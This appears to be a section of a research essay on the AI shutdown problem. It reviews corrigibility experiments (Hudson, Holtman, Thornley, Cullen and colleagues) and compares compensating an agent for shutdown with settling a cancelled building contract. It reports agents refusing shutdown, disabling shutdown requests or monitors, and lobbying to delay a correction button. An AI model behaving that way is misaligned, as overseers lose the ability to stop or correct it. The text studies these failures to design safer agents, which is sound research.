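### Rewarding agents for accepting shutdown

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) came close to testing a compensating reward, using simple agents that learned to move around a grid. An agent earned a reward of 32 for reaching a target, discounted by 5% for each step. On the way, it crossed a tile that triggered a shutdown request with 90% probability. The agent could refuse, or detour to a button that turned the requests off.

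Some agents also earned a reward of 2 for accepting shutdown, and others earned 128. Both groups accepted in only 6% to 9% of runs, much like agents that earned nothing for it. The reward of 2 was probably too small to matter, but 128 was four times what the target was worth. In theory, the agents offered 128 should have sought shutdown, even stepping back onto the tile until they were asked to shut down. They may never have learned how much the reward was worth, because Hudson first trained them on routes on which they refused shutdown.

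In a second experiment, agents collected fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit triggered a request to change their objective. When the reward for accepting was 1, they accepted in about 5% of runs. When it was 64, they accepted in 74% to 96%, depending on how much fruit there was. Hudson reports in the main text that these agents often passed over ripe fruit to find fruit that would trigger the change, but writes in an appendix that they did not home in on that fruit. Hudson did not set any of these rewards equal to what the agent would lose, so neither experiment tests utility indifference itself.

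Hudson's own method is closer to it. The agent first gets the ability to refuse shutdown without penalty. For each action, it then receives the score it predicts it would achieve under its original goal if it refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. Suppose reaching the target scores 10, or 9 after the detour, and the bonus is 1.

| Action | Original goal | Hudson's version |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
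| Go straight there, accept shutdown | 1 | 11 |
| Switch off the requests first, then refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Switch off the requests first, then accept | 9 | 10 |

Like a correction term, this method compensates the agent with the value it forecasts it would have got from continuing. The agents accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs in two versions of the grid, about as often as the tile triggered a shutdown request. Agents that Hudson had made unable to refuse, by contrast, disabled the requests in most runs. But an agent that values each action as if it will refuse shutdown has no more reason to prepare for shutdown than a utility-indifferent agent does.

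Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the new goal in a prompt. With this prompt, the models disabled a monitor that could shut them down in 1% of cases, down from 73%. Their instructions were to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to do it, so the drop may be another example of obedience.

### Holtman's car factory

Before language models became the usual subjects of such tests, researchers simulated ideal agents. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, programmed one that runs a car factory for 25 time steps and can predict the future perfectly. It gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people press a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2. The agent can build nine cars in a step instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby to change when the button is pressed.

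Without compensation, the agent lobbied to delay the button press, and if its lobbying was effective enough, nobody pressed the button at all. Holtman first adjusted the rewards by hand. Raising the post-press reward for electric cars to 2 stopped the lobbying. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. When the agent instead calculated its own correction, it didn't lobby, however effective lobbying would have been.

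The simulation also reproduced the problem of overreliance. The agent spent the sixth step upgrading its assembly line to double its output of petrol cars, although it knew the press was about to make the upgrade useless. It also would not give up one car to protect its ability to build electric cars, which it would need after the press.

Holtman solved the second problem by adding a penalty of 10,000 to the normal objective whenever the agent's prospects after a button press fell below a set minimum. The correction term doesn't offset this penalty, though it would offset one in the shutdown objective. The same approach might work for the construction machines that don't stop, if designers could define the minimum. But Holtman warns that a similar penalty, applied when the agent lets anything alter its objective, could lead it to devote a lot of resources to protection against giant meteorites.

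### Does the agent have to be exactly indifferent?

If an agent is allowed to encourage its own shutdown, as in the version of the shutdown problem that Thorstad proposed in June 2026, its compensation must be high enough but need not be exact. Designers unsure whether the right amount was 50 or 70 could choose 100. But Soares and colleagues' second theorem still applies, so an overcompensated agent might do damage to get itself shut down. Thorstad's version covers only existential catastrophes, so the case for an upper limit remains in ordinary work. An agent overcompensated only in catastrophic situations would have to recognise them, and might have a reason to create them.

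Thorstad also argues that a shutdown request changes what the agent believes. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 from carrying on and 0 from stopping. After the request, it believes there is a one-in-five chance that carrying on will cause harm worth −100. Carrying on is now worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the agent prefers to stop even without compensation. A cancellation notice doesn't usually have this effect on a builder, whose lost profit is the same whatever the buyer's reasons.

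This works only if the agent cares about the harm. Thorstad thinks critics have not shown that agents would care so little about people that they would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe. That is a fair challenge to predictions of disaster, but compensation is meant as a safeguard in case an agent's values turn out wrong, and an agent that reliably cared about the harm would hardly need that safeguard.

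Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls exact indifference a "knife edge" and proposes an alternative without compensation. The agent would have preferences between courses of action that end in shutdown after the same length of time, but not between those of different lengths, however good or bad they were. In a simple case, it would pick a length at random and then do as well as it could in that time. A builder who is indifferent between finishing and a payment of 60 will prefer cancellation if the payment rises to 61, but Thornley's agent would still have no preference between two lengths if one became slightly better. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores the probabilities of different shutdown times and so won't give anything up to change them.

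In *Towards shutdownable agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models this way, giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. They then offered the models chances to delay shutdown by giving something up, which is closer to a test of indifference than asking them to stop. The average probability of taking the offer fell from 62% to 30% in one model and from 42% to 23% in the other. The second model also became reluctant to delay shutdown when delaying would have improved its score whatever the length, which the theory doesn't require.

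Thorstad objects that this approach sacrifices too much performance. Half the time, an agent with no preference about how long it runs will pass up a harmless chance to run longer, even if it could achieve far more by doing so. Cullen and colleagues measure an agent's usefulness only against other agents that run for the same length of time, and they accept that this differs from the ordinary meaning of "usefulness".

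Other researchers would rank shutdown above the task instead of balancing the two. Benavoli and colleagues give the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward total can meet all five of the 2015 requirements across a class of environments in which the agent can tamper with its own rewards. It proposes separate rewards ranked in a fixed order, with safety first. The termination clause also puts stopping before payment.

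### What a contractor has that an agent lacks

A contractor has reasons to accept cancellation that don't appear in the settlement formula, and the earlier examples show how much they could matter.

The builder with the profitable contract gains 2 on average from a lobbying campaign that costs 1. Suppose it also expects to earn 30 from the same buyer's future jobs, and the campaign has a 5% chance of losing them. The expected cost of lobbying is then 2.5, so the builder accepts the settlement, even though it is 10 short of full compensation. Concern for its reputation raises the shortfall it will tolerate from 5 to 12.5. A bare utility maximiser has no reason to protect future jobs unless its objective includes them, so its compensation has to be more accurate.

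A builder whose contract is cancelled can use its staff and machinery for other customers, but an agent that is shut down has only what its shutdown objective gives it. Language models complicate this comparison because the same model may be working for thousands of other people when one operator stops it. Whether that makes stopping easier depends on whether the model has learned to care about one task or about its work in general.

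The law can also punish a contractor after the work has ended. A builder that sabotages the job risks a termination for default, and one that inflates its claim risks prosecution. An AI agent has no property for a court to take. Its developer or operator may be liable, which gives them a reason to be careful, but that liability affects the agent's choices only if its objective or training accounts for it.

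Finally, a contractor can refuse to sign. If the settlement terms are too harsh, it can ask for a higher price or work for someone else, so the buyer learns whether its terms are acceptable. An agent doesn't choose its operator or negotiate its correction term, so people might find out that the term was too low only when the agent resisted shutdown. However, designers have some control over an agent's goals, which a buyer doesn't have over a contractor's.
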